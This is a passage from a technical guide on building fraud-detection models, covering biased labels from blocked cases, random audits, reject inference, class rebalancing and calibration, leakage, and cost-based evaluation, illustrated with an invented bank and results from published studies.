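| 2 | 5% | 9.8% | 9,650 | 759 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 14.3% | 14,120 | 824 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 5% | 18.5% | 18,360 | 865 | 4.5% |

The bank records every block as a fraud, so its data show 100% precision in every round. The real experiment may have had a similar result. If a fifth of the applicants were older, as in the data behind the public account-opening collection, rates of 30% for older applicants and 15% for the rest would average 18%.

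The researchers also tried a common fairness remedy, setting a separate threshold for each age group so that both groups had the same false positive rate on the recorded labels. The gap between the groups on the true labels still tended to widen. Pombal and colleagues point out on their poster for the paper that the remedy worked less well over time, though it still appeared to work on the recorded data. Dropping the oldest training data seemed to bring the believed and true rates closer together, but it widened the gap between the groups.

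The experiment covers one bank and four rounds, and it assumes that nobody checks blocked applicants. A bank that investigates some of the applicants it blocks would add fewer false labels. Still, these errors are more worrying than the one-off label errors that Feedzai researchers tested elsewhere, because each round adds to the errors of the last.

### Letting some cases through

A bank can check whether its blocks are correct by letting some of the transactions it would block go through. Tax and colleagues describe a control group, a random share of cases that a company always approves. The labels from this group are unbiased, but the company knowingly lets some fraud through to get them.

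Suppose the invented bank accepts a random 5% of the applicants it would have blocked. About 32 of these 279 people are fraudsters, who cost the bank about £24,000 at £762 each. The other 247 are honest and are worth about £49,000, at the £200 of future profit each assumed in the previous section. The bank would learn that only about 11% of the people it blocks are fraudsters, give or take four percentage points, and that it was refusing too many people.

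The bank can then count each released case 20 times in training, so that the 279 stand in for everyone it blocked. Tax and colleagues warn that corrections of this kind make a model's predictions more variable, possibly by enough to cancel the benefit. Here, 32 frauds would have to represent 639, and only about three of the 32 would come from group B. The bank would need to release a larger share of that group's blocked applicants to learn much about them.

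#### Choosing partly at random

Insurers have a similar problem, because they learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated two ways of choosing which claims to investigate. An insurer that always investigated the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud could fail to learn the model's correct weights, however many claims it investigated. An insurer that picked claims at random, with chances proportional to the predicted probability, appeared to learn them. The paper also proves that the insurer can update its model as if it had picked claims purely at random, provided its choices depend only on past data.

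If the invented bank filled all 2,000 review slots this way, it would find roughly 300 frauds instead of 440. If it used the method for only a tenth of the slots, it would give up far fewer of those detections but learn more slowly.

#### Exploring within limits

*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) describes a lending method that limits the losses from exploration in advance. The lender first accepts applicants from the groups and risk levels it already knows well. It then accepts a few others, but only as many as would keep it within its default limit if every one of them defaulted. For example, suppose defaulters may make up at most 15% of accepted applicants, and the lender has accepted 1,000 familiar applicants, of whom at most 7.5% will default. It can then accept 88 unfamiliar ones, because 75 + 88 defaults among 1,088 loans is just under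 15%.

Under a fairness rule, each group gets a share of those 88 places roughly proportional to its share of the unfamiliar applicants, so groups that the lender has mostly refused in the past get more of the places.

Keswani and colleagues tested the method on census records of about 251,000 Californians, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for repaying a loan. A good loan earned $200 and a bad one lost $500. Over 40 rounds, the version with fairness rules in both steps earned an average of $74,100 a round, compared with $71,100 for a fair model that never explored and $75,700 for an ideal model trained on complete data. The share of good borrowers accepted differed by 6 percentage points between Black and white applicants, compared with 11 without exploration. An earlier exploration method with no cap on bad loans lost $14,700 a round.

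The differences in revenue between the first three are well within the variation from run to run, so exploration seems to have cost little, but the test does not show that it increases revenue. On the German credit data, the fully fair version earned about the same as the model that never explored.

### Random audits and the work they create

A bank also needs to know how much fraud it approves. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a framework for deciding when a bank has enough evidence to let a model act without a person. Low-scoring cases get automatic approval, high-scoring ones get an automatic block, and reviewers handle the rest. Investigators also audit a random share of all cases to establish the truth. The bank may approve cases below a given score automatically only if

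upper estimate of the fraud rate among audited cases + L × average age of the audits ≤ the bank's limit

L is the fastest rise in the fraud rate that the bank plans for. The bank has to choose L because it can't learn from old audits what is happening now. Deng proves that, without some assumption about how fast risk changes, the same evidence could mean that all current decisions are wrong or that none are.

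Deng tested the framework on public datasets with simulated audits. In the data on online card purchases, the bank had 6,643 usable audits on the first test day, 85 of which (1.3%) had found fraud. The upper estimate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the rule approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments automatically and sent 490 to reviewers. Another 308 audits brought the total to 798 reviews, or 24% of payments. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.5%) turned out to be fraudulent.

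This result assumed that risk did not change. The audits were 15 days old on average, so allowing for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day would have added 0.15 points and exceeded the limit. The bank would then have had to approve fewer payments automatically.

Auditing too few or too many cases leaves people with more payments to review. On the same data, with labels arriving three days late, auditing 5% of cases left people reviewing 27% of all payments, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23%, but auditing 20% and 30% raised it to 30% and 38%, because the audits themselves created so much work. Late labels also weaken the evidence. On the ULB card data, with 10% of cases audited, the evidence was strong enough for automation about 25% of the time when labels arrived immediately and 3% of the time when they took seven hours.

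Automatic blocking was harder to justify. When at most 5% of blocked cases could be honest, only a dataset of cryptocurrency transactions ever produced enough evidence to allow it.

The limit also has to suit the fraud rate. On the public account-opening data, Deng's 2% limit let the model approve more than 99% of applications automatically, even with a large allowance for rising risk. Only 1.3% of those applications were fraudulent, so approving everyone would also have met the limit. The invented bank, with 0.38% fraud among the applicants it accepts, would need a limit of perhaps 0.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.5% would take about 600 audits, even if none of them found fraud. Checking group B separately would take another 600.

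### Refused borrowers

Many lenders estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues could test such estimates because the lender Monedo, where three of them had worked, had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of those borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had chosen to accept.

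They trained models on the accepted borrowers, with and without estimated outcomes for refused applicants, and tested them on the random loans. The last column shows the share of loans that would go bad if the lender accepted the safest-looking 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
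| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Give accepted borrowers who resemble them more weight | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label only a carefully chosen few | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every refused applicant as bad did the most harm, although most of them probably were bad. Monedo accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, and its figures imply that roughly three quarters or more of those it refused would have fallen behind on repayments. Labelling every blocked applicant as bad would do far more harm at the invented bank, where nine in ten of them are honest.

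The researchers' own method performed best. It sets aside refused applicants who are either so similar to accepted ones that they add little, or so different that any estimate would be a guess. A simple logistic regression then labels only the remaining applicants it can classify with the most confidence. The method adds more applicants labelled bad than good, because refused applicants are riskier. It then trains a boosted-tree model on the enlarged data and repeats the process until results stop improving.

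Estimated outcomes helped much more in testing models than in training them. When the researchers tested a model only on accepted borrowers, their estimate of its AUC was off by 0.123 on average. The error fell to 0.011 when they included refused applicants and drew each one's outcome at random many times, using the probability from an earlier score. They estimate that better testing was worth about $29 on an average loan of $375, because it led the lender to a better acceptance rate, while better training was worth about $3. Both require a lender to keep data on people it turned away, which raises privacy questions.

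Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious approach that does not guess individual outcomes. The lender sets a lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment for each refused applicant and trains against the worst case in that range. For logistic regression, they prove that the distance between the resulting weights and those from complete data is at most a constant times the average of

(1 if refused, 0 if accepted) × (highest chance − lowest chance)

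If a lender refuses 5% of applicants and knows nothing about them, each refused applicant's probability of default could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The average width of this range over all applicants is 0.05, counting accepted applicants as zero. If the lender can narrow the range for each refused applicant to 20 percentage points, the average falls to 0.01.

### Waiting for labels to mature

A bank can reduce the number of missed frauds recorded as legitimate by waiting for late reports before it trusts the labels. To decide how long to wait, it can check how quickly frauds were reported in months old enough that reports have stopped coming in. If 95% of those frauds were reported within 90 days, the bank can leave the latest 90 days out of training, or treat unreported transactions from that period as unknown rather than legitimate.

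Waiting doesn't help with blocked cases, and it makes the training data older, so the model may rely on clues that fraudsters have since learned to avoid. In another experiment in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, models trained with clues that disappeared in the test months were less accurate and less fair than models trained without them, because they had not learned other useful patterns.

Some systems therefore use labels that arrive quickly separately from those that arrive late. Tax and colleagues describe a method that trains one model on investigators' findings, which arrive quickly, and another on later reports. *SR-Fraud* updates its rules once a week, using only payments whose outcomes are known.

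### Checks before training

The most useful check is to count the confirmed frauds by group and by label source. The table shows these counts for the invented bank, assuming that it released 5% of its blocked applicants and that two thirds of the missed frauds were later discovered.

| Label source | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, never checked | 4,779 | 531 |
| Released at random, then confirmed as fraud | 29 | 3 |
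| Accepted, then reported as fraud | 217 | 24 |
| All cases recorded as fraud | 5,025 | 558 |
| Confirmed frauds | 246 | 27 |
| True frauds | 900 | 100 |

The bank's records show 558 frauds in group B, but the bank has confirmed only 27 of them. By the rule of thumb of at least ten frauds per feature, the 27 confirmed frauds are enough for a separate model with two features.

Four other checks need only data that most banks already have:

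- **Overlap with the last model.** Work out what share of the fraud labels are blocks that nobody checked. Here it is 95%, so a model trained on these labels would mostly learn to copy the last one.
- **Recent months.** Compare the recorded fraud rate month by month. A fall in the latest months may only mean that reports have not arrived yet.
- **False positives on known cases.** Recalculate the false positive rate for each group, using released or audited cases to estimate how many blocked applicants were honest. If the result is well above the rate on the ordinary validation data, the labels are hiding false alarms.
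- **Manual overrides.** Count how often staff overruled the model for reasons that are not in the data. Reweighting cannot correct for reasons the bank never recorded. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, a statistical method designed for such hidden reasons beat their own only when staff overruled more than 20% of decisions.

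## Whether to rebalance the training data

Even when a bank trusts its labels, it has about 99 legitimate applications for every fraud. The usual remedy in machine learning is to change that mix before training. For most fraud models, this does little more than lowering the threshold would, and it distorts the probabilities that a cost-based threshold depends on. The main exceptions are neural networks and datasets too large to train on in full.

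### Four ways to change the mix

Suppose the invented bank knows all its labels again and wants its 1,000 frauds and 99,000 legitimate applications to count equally in training.

Random undersampling keeps every fraud and a random selection of the legitimate cases. The bank draws 1,000 of the 99,000 legitimate applications and trains on them together with the 1,000 frauds. Training is fast, but the model has few examples of honest customers to learn from. If 99 honest applicants share an unusual pattern, such as a foreign phone number and no credit history, the sample will contain about one of them.

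Random oversampling keeps all the data and duplicates frauds. The bank draws frauds at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has 99,000, so each real fraud appears about 99 times. But a flexible model can memorise the copies. A decision tree branch that used to contain one odd fraud now contains about 99 identical ones, which looks like strong evidence of a pattern.

SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), which Chawla and colleagues published in 2002, creates new frauds between existing ones:

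1. Put all features on a common scale, so that income in euros does not swamp age in years.
2. Pick a real fraud and find its five nearest neighbours among the other frauds.
3. Choose one of the five at random, and draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
4. For each feature, set the new fraud's value to a + u · (b − a), where a is the value of the first fraud and b that of its neighbour.
5. Repeat until there are enough frauds.

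If one fraudster claims an income of €20,000 and asks for a credit limit of €1,000, a neighbour has €30,000 and €3,000, and u is 0.3, the new fraud has an income of €23,000 and a limit of €1,600. The method works less well for yes-or-no features. No applicant can have a value halfway between a valid and an invalid phone number, so versions of SMOTE for mixed data use the most common category among the neighbours instead. The method also needs complete records to calculate distances. Liu and Luo (2026), in *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, point out that a team has to fill in missing values first, which adds another source of error. And if one fraud used a stolen identity and its neighbour an invented one, the point between them may resemble neither kind, or may look like an honest applicant.

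Class weights change the training penalty instead of the data. The bank multiplies the penalty for each fraud by 99, which most software offers as a single setting. For logistic regression, the total penalty is then the same as if each fraud appeared in the data 99 times.

### What happens to the probabilities

All four methods train the model as if half of all applications were fraudulent. With undersampling, a bank can calculate the resulting error exactly. Dropping legitimate cases at random thins them out equally at every score, while all the frauds stay. If the bank keeps a share β of the legitimate cases, the odds of fraud therefore rise by a factor of 1/β everywhere. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen, Johnson and Bontempi worked out how to reverse this in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (2015):

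p = β · q / (β · q + 1 − q)

Here q is the probability from the model trained on the undersampled data, and p is the corrected one.

At the invented bank, β is 1,000 / 99,000, or 1/99. An application with a true 1% chance of fraud has odds of 1 to 99. After the bank drops 98 of every 99 legitimate cases, those odds become 1 to 1 in the training data, so the model predicts 50%. Putting 0.5 into the formula gives 0.00505 / (0.00505 + 0.5), which is 1% again.

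| True probability of fraud | Prediction after undersampling to equal classes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 6.9% (an average fraud) | 88% |
| 50% | 99% |

If a bank forgot the correction and applied its 2% cost-based threshold to these predictions, it would flag about 82,000 of its 99,000 honest applicants, because a predicted 2% now corresponds to a true fraud probability of 0.02%.

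The correction leaves the order of the cases unchanged and needs no extra data, but it cannot recover the information in the dropped cases. In the one-score example, the bank estimates the distance between the average scores of fraud and legitimate applications. The standard error of that estimate is 0.032 with all 99,000 legitimate cases, 0.033 with 10,000 and 0.045 with 1,000. A bank that undersamples only to save computing time should therefore keep about ten legitimate cases per fraud rather than one, and use the corresponding β in the formula.

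The formula is less reliable for the other methods. Copying frauds or giving them more weight raises the predictions by an amount that depends on how closely the model fits its training cases, and SMOTE changes what the frauds look like as well as how many there are.

### Tests on patients' data

Medical researchers have studied the side effects of rebalancing most thoroughly. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made logistic regression greatly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome, without improving its ranking of patients. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to several machine-learning methods in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*. Models trained on the original mix were always at least as well calibrated as the rebalanced models, and standard recalibration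 of the rebalanced models did not fully restore their calibration.

Andersen and colleagues then checked this on real data from their ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and on three versions with equal classes, made by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. They resampled only the training data and tested every version on cases with the original mix of classes.

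The reported calibration intercepts measure how far the probabilities moved. The table converts two sets of them into the actual risk of a patient whose predicted risk is 50%.

| Task | Share with the outcome | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes (boosted trees) | 4.0% | 45% | 3% | 4% | 14% |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care (boosted trees) | 4.6% | 49% | 4% | 29% | 41% |

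After undersampling, a prediction of 50% corresponds to a true risk close to the prevalence, as expected from the formula and as it did at the invented bank. Oversampling had the same effect on the diabetes model but a much weaker one on the intensive-care model, probably because that model fitted the copied deaths so closely that the copies hardly changed its predictions for other patients. Applying the undersampling formula to the oversampled intensive-care model would have made its probabilities far too low.

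Rebalancing hardly changed how well the models ranked cases. The typical change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE, and the figure for undersampling could be due to chance. Undersampling clearly raised AUC in only one task, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where a random forest's rose from 0.88 to 0.91. That dataset has more than 60,000 rare cases, so even the reduced training data was large. Even there, the model's average precision, which is its precision averaged over all levels of recall, fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

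Rebalancing gave worse results when there were few rare cases. Logistic regression models predicting deaths from heart disease, which occurred in about 3% of 5,636 patients, had an AUC of 0.73 on the original data, 0.65 after undersampling and 0.62 after SMOTE.

Andersen and colleagues tested only equal class sizes. They suggest that a milder ratio, such as four common cases for each rare one, might distort the probabilities less. They did not test whether recalibration would have corrected the probabilities.

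### Whether recalibration repairs the damage

Recalibration means learning a second, much simpler model that converts the first model's scores into probabilities, using cases that the first model did not train on and that have the real class mix. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

log-odds of fraud = a + b · (log-odds from the model)

For the bank's undersampled model, the best values would be b = 1 and a = −4.6. Since −4.6 is the natural logarithm of 1/99, Platt scaling would make the same correction as the formula. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function, which can follow any shape that never goes down but needs more frauds to do so reliably.

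Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested both on five public datasets with between 1.9 and 70 common cases for each rare one. He trained random forests and boosted trees on each dataset, using ten random starts. To measure calibration, he sorted the predictions into ten bands and averaged the gaps between the predicted and actual share of rare cases, giving more weight to bands with more predictions.

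| Training data | Calibration error | AUC | F1 at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |

Undersampling had the highest F1 but by far the worst calibration, so a team that chose its method by F1 would have picked the model with the least trustworthy probabilities. On the most unbalanced dataset, which has only 34 rare cases, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because a model trained on a balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But balancing also makes the rare class look as common as the other, so the comparison cannot separate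 this effect from that of the small sample. With 1.4% rare cases, the shift in the class mix would produce a large error by itself.

After recalibration, the SMOTE models had lower error than the original model, but Liu did not recalibrate the original model, which might have improved as much. Recalibration also eliminated SMOTE's small advantage in AUC because it used up 30% of the training data, and the recalibrated models ranked cases about as well as the original.

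Liu also tried the undersampling formula on boosted trees trained with SMOTE. The formula raised the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. On an income dataset, the formula more than doubled the error. He thinks the formula fails because SMOTE alters the pattern of the rare cases. The medical results suggest that the correction also overshoots, because SMOTE often shifts the probabilities much less than the formula assumes.

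### Why rebalancing seems to help

Many published comparisons nevertheless report large gains from rebalancing. They usually measure performance with F1, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and depends on the threshold. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of legitimate cases that the model clears, also depends on the threshold. If a researcher trains one model on the original data and another on rebalanced data, then classifies with both at 50%, that cutoff is effectively a different threshold for each model. The difference in scores can then reflect the thresholds as much as the models.

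The next table shows this effect for the invented bank, using the same ranking of applications in every row. Balancing the classes and using a 50% threshold gives the same decisions as keeping the original data and using a 1% threshold.

| Training mix and threshold | Frauds caught | False alarms | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50% | 97 | 48 | 0.17 | 55% | 45,200 |
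| Original, 16% | 319 | 669 | 0.32 | 66% | 34,700 |
| Original, 2% | 745 | 8,900 | 0.14 | 83% | 21,650 |
| Equal classes, 50% | 841 | 15,707 | 0.10 | 84% | 23,600 |

Rebalancing raises balanced accuracy from 55% to 84%, so a researcher using that measure would conclude that it had greatly improved the model, while one using F1 would conclude that it had made the model worse. The row with the lowest cost does not have the best score on either measure.

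Kim and Park (2026), in *Density-Ratio Rescoring for Imbalanced Classification Using Raking Duals and Classifier Scores*, recall two results that explain the pattern. With calibrated probabilities, balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold equals the prevalence, and F1 is highest when the threshold equals half of the best F1, here 0.16. Rebalancing to equal classes has the same effect as setting the threshold to the prevalence, so it suits balanced accuracy. It amounts to assuming that a missed fraud costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, whatever the bank's real costs are.

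### The 45-task study

Musayev separated the effect of the threshold from that of SMOTE. For each of 45 tasks, he held back part of the training data, chose the threshold with the highest F1 on it, and then measured F1 on test cases not used for training or tuning. Compared with a model trained without SMOTE and using a 50% threshold, tuning the threshold raised F1 by 0.059 on average. SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised it by 0.076, so SMOTE itself added 0.017. The median gain was 0.026 in both cases, so in a typical comparison SMOTE added practically nothing.

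Averages by type of model show where the extra gain came from.

| Model | Gain from tuning alone | Gain from SMOTE and tuning | Added by SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 | −0.039 |
| Boosted trees | 0.057 | 0.036 | −0.021 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 | −0.009 |
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 | 0.135 |

SMOTE gave slightly worse results than tuning alone for three of the four kinds of model, but much better results for the neural network. Musayev's network stopped training once its results levelled off. Work by Bachoc and colleagues on slow learning of minorities suggests that results can level off before a network has learned much about the rare cases, and SMOTE gives it more of them in every pass. Class weights might have had a similar effect, but the software he used does not offer them for this kind of network. For the other three kinds, class weights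 with a tuned threshold gave an average gain of 0.055, compared with 0.067 from tuning alone.

None of the 45 tasks concerns fraud. Thirty use artificial data, and the other fifteen come from only three sources, on handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine. Musayev calls this the study's main weakness. The artificial data may also favour SMOTE, because the software that made it places each class in bell-shaped clusters, which are tidier than real frauds, and a point between two neighbouring rare cases in such a cluster is nearly always realistic.

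On the ULB card data, SMOTE lowered F1 by 0.023 for the random forest and by 0.092 for logistic regression. Class weights lowered the random forest's F1 by 0.017. SMOTE helped the boosted trees, raising their AUC from 0.791 to 0.972 and bringing their F1 to 0.842. Changing the decision threshold could not have improved their ranking of payments. Even with SMOTE, the boosted trees performed worse than the random forest without rebalancing.

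SMOTE inflated the scores so much that the best threshold for both the boosted trees and the neural network was about 0.98. Leaving it at 0.5 would have flagged a great many honest cardholders.

### Two larger benchmarks

*CLIMB* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 methods on 73 real datasets, using a single decision tree as the basic model. On the six datasets with more than 50 common cases for each rare one, the plain tree had an average precision of 42.6 out of 100. Oversampling and class weights both gave 41.7, SMOTE gave 37.1 and undersampling gave 18.9. But undersampling raised balanced accuracy from 74.6 to 81.8, as we would expect from the reasoning about thresholds.

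The best result, 57.5, came from a self-paced ensemble. This method trains 100 trees, each on all the rare cases and a different small sample of the common ones, and uses the errors of the earlier trees to choose the later samples. Each tree leaves out most of the common cases, but together the trees use many more of them. The ensemble had an advantage, however, because it was compared with a single tree. A plain forest of 100 trees trained on the original data would have been a fairer comparison, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

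Label errors did more harm than imbalance in these tests. When Liu and colleagues gave the wrong label to 10% of the rare cases and an equal number of common ones, performance fell about as much as when they made the imbalance six times as severe. A bank with a month to improve its model would probably gain more from checking labels than from comparing versions of SMOTE.

Liu and Luo used a stronger basic model, XGBoost, and tested more than 40 methods on 57 datasets. On the 34 datasets with two classes, the average F1, counting both classes equally, was 60.9 out of 100 for plain XGBoost, 60.8 with resampling, and 68.4 with class weights and other changes to the training penalty. Individual resampling methods ranged from 36.7 to 70.5, so the choice of method mattered more than whether to resample. Methods that change the penalty also stayed fast on large data, while resampling methods that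 search for neighbours, like SMOTE, could become very slow.

The researchers tuned the models' settings but not the threshold, so the 7.5-point gain is weaker evidence for class weights than it looks. Plain XGBoost could have achieved an unknown share of that gain with a tuned threshold alone. In Musayev's tests, where every method had a tuned threshold, class weights had no such advantage.

### Resampling before the split

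Musayev found published F1 scores for the ULB card data that range from about 0.70 to more than 0.98. Part of this spread arises because some researchers resampled the data before setting aside the test cases. Kabane (2024) showed in a controlled comparison that resampling first inflates XGBoost's results on card fraud. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (Hayat and Magnier) lists this mistake among the field's faults, along with vague reporting, failure to test on later payments, and tuning for recall alone.

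Rebalancing the data before splitting off a test set leaks information from the training set into the test set. Suppose the invented bank copies its frauds until each appears 99 times, then moves a random fifth of all rows into the test set. Each fraud will have about 20 copies in the test set and 79 in the training set, so a model that has only memorised the training data will recognise almost every test fraud. SMOTE creates new frauds instead of exact copies, but a synthetic fraud in the test set often lies on a line between two real ones in the training set.

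The second problem is that the test set is now half fraudulent, which makes precision look far better than it will be in use, even if the model memorises nothing. At the invented bank, a model that catches 84% of frauds and flags 16% of honest applicants has a precision of 84% on such a test set. On real applications, of which 1% are fraudulent, its precision is 5%.

Resampling therefore has to come after the split and use only the training part. The same order applies to scaling the features and choosing which ones to keep, since both can otherwise carry information from the test cases into training.

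### Generated frauds, second scores and agents

Some researchers now generate artificial frauds with neural networks instead of SMOTE. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces artificial frauds while another tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve as they compete. In *Q-SYNTH*, Innan, El Alami and colleagues (2026) replaced the first network with a simulated quantum circuit and tested it on the ULB card data. SMOTE's frauds matched the real ones most closely when each feature was compared separately. The ordinary GAN often gave the best detection, and the quantum version ranked between the two on most measures.

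Innan and colleagues' detection figures show the problem with half-fraudulent tests. A random forest trained with the quantum circuit's frauds reached 95% recall and 98% precision on a test set with as many frauds as legitimate payments. One trained on the original data reached 79% and 97% on a test set with the real mix. The first model flagged 2.4% of legitimate payments, so at the real fraud rate of 0.17% its precision would be about 6.5%, compared with 97% for the second. Innan and colleagues also chose the features using all the labelled data, including the test cases. Their comparison between generators may still hold, but their results do not show that adding generated frauds works better than leaving the data alone.

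Kim and Park keep the original class mix and add information to the score. Their method weights the legitimate cases so that the weighted averages of their features come close to those of the frauds. The weights show in which direction frauds differ from legitimate cases, and the method uses this to give every new case a second score. The final score is the ordinary model's score plus half of the second score, once both are on the same scale. On 24 datasets and with five kinds of model, average precision rose on every dataset, by 0.034 on average. An older method uses the same weights to pick legitimate cases, relabel them as rare and retrain on the rebalanced data. Its average precision was 0.092 lower than that of the combined score, which suggests that the weights contain useful information and that rebalancing loses some of it.

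*SAGE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models examine a fraud dataset, write the training code and revise it over several rounds. On the ULB card data it reached an F1 of 0.867, compared with 0.858 for a team of three human data scientists, a difference well within the variation between runs. In one logged run, on online card purchases, the first version used a class weight of 27.58, the ratio of legitimate purchases to frauds, and kept the 50% threshold. Recall was 83%, but only 34% of the flagged purchases were fraudulent. In the next version the system cut the weight to 15, raised the threshold to 55%, enlarged the model and added features, and precision rose to 63%. Because it made all these changes at once, the log does not show how much of the gain came from lowering the weight.

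### When to rebalance, and in what order

A bank should rebalance only if doing so improves the ranking of cases, because it can get any other benefit by moving the threshold. To find out, it can train the model with and without rebalancing, using several random starts, and compare average precision on later cases that have the real class mix. If the difference is no larger than the variation between starts, the bank should keep the original data.

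The comparison is most likely to be useful for neural networks, and for boosted trees that rank cases much worse than a random forest does on the same data. For both, class weights are the simplest method to try first. Undersampling and SMOTE are the riskiest methods when the data contain only a few dozen frauds. A bank with more data than it can process should undersample to about ten legitimate cases per fraud and apply the correction. Rebalancing between groups of customers has a different purpose and needs a separate test.

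Whatever the bank decides, the steps go in this order:

1. Split the cases by date into a training part, a calibration part and a test part. Leave the class mix of the last two alone.
2. Train on the first part, with any resampling or weighting applied there only.
3. If the bank undersampled, correct the probabilities with the formula. Then recalibrate on the calibration part and check that cases scored at about 2% really do contain about 2% fraud. If this part has few frauds, Platt scaling is safer than isotonic regression, because it has only two numbers to estimate.
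4. Set the threshold from the costs of the two errors.
5. Measure the result on the test part, once.

The bank must set the threshold after recalibration, since a score of 0.5 can mean a 50% chance of fraud in one version of the model and a 1% chance in the next. It must also repeat steps 3 and 4 whenever it changes a class weight or a sampling ratio. If it sets the threshold by F1 or by trial, rather than from costs, it needs another set of untouched cases to do so. Musayev looked for a way to tell in advance whether such tuning was worthwhile but did not find one. Over 540 tests, how badly calibrated a model was had almost no relation to how much it gained from a new threshold. He recommends always tuning the threshold, because it takes seconds and needs no retraining.

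## Measuring missed fraud overall and in each group

A bank needs to know how much fraud its model and threshold will miss among customers the model has not seen, and in which groups. At the invented bank, a 2% threshold misses 26% of the fraud in group A and 57% in group B when the features predict fraud less well in B. A bank can find such a gap only by counting each group's frauds separately, and the count for a small group can be far off.

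### Later cases with the real mix

Test cases should come from after the training period. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* trains on one week of card payments, skips a week to allow for late fraud reports, and tests on the following week. It also removes cards from the test week that the bank already knew were compromised, since catching those again wouldn't show that the model can find new fraud.

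A single test week can be unusual. In the payment stream behind *SR-Fraud*, confirmed frauds ranged from 38 to 235 a week over nine weeks. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation strategies* recommends repeating the test with the training and test windows moved back in time, which gives several estimates and a confidence interval.

Every feature must also contain only information the bank would have had at the time. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that lists 294 papers, across 17 fields, whose models had access to information that should have been withheld.

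The test data also need the real mix of fraud and legitimate cases, because a higher share of fraud inflates precision. The *SR-Fraud* test data include every fraud but only a sample of the legitimate payments, which raised the fraud rate to 5.04%. A team that kept one legitimate payment in ten can correct the precision figure by counting each false alarm as ten.

### Measures tied to a decision

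Recall means little without the corresponding false positive rate. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, reports that one detector's recall was 26% at a review budget of 1%, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. The bank's equivalent is 64% recall at a false positive rate of 5%.

A team may block a different share of honest sessions than it aimed for. In three runs of the same benchmark, the developers aimed to block at most 1% of honest sessions and blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5%. Many sessions shared the highest score, so no threshold could separate them. A report should therefore give the achieved rate.

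If reviewers can check only a fixed number of cases, precision within that number is more useful. In the handbook's example, a simple decision tree ranks each day's payments and investigators check the top 100. On the first day, 26 of the 100 were fraudulent, a precision of 26%. There were only 55 frauds that day, so a perfect model would have scored 55%. Over the week, the tree found about half of the frauds. The handbook also counts cards instead of payments, because an investigator who calls a cardholder checks all the recent payments at once.

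Neither measure accounts for payment amounts. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* measures the share of fraudulent dollars caught when reviewers check the top-ranked 1% of payments. On the online card purchases, sorting by fraud score caught 19% of the fraudulent dollars, and sorting by score times amount caught 38%, but the share of flagged dollars that were fraudulent fell from 89% to 33%. Multiplying the score by the square root of the amount caught 34% and kept the ranking much closer to the original. On the simulated card data, sorting by score alone already caught 99%, so that dataset is too easy to show much difference between methods.

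#### Expected cost

Expected cost combines missed frauds and false alarms in one figure, and a model that looks good on other measures can do badly on it. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) tested a model on the last fifth of the online purchases, which included 4,064 frauds. The model caught 1,141 of them with 190 false alarms, a recall of 28% and a precision of 86%. The paper's cost measure counts each missed fraud as 1 and each false alarm as 13. On that measure, the model's errors cost 5,393, while flagging nothing would cost 4,064. A much stricter threshold caught 230 frauds with 11 false alarms and lowered the cost to 3,977. At a bank where a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm, the first threshold would clearly be better than the second.

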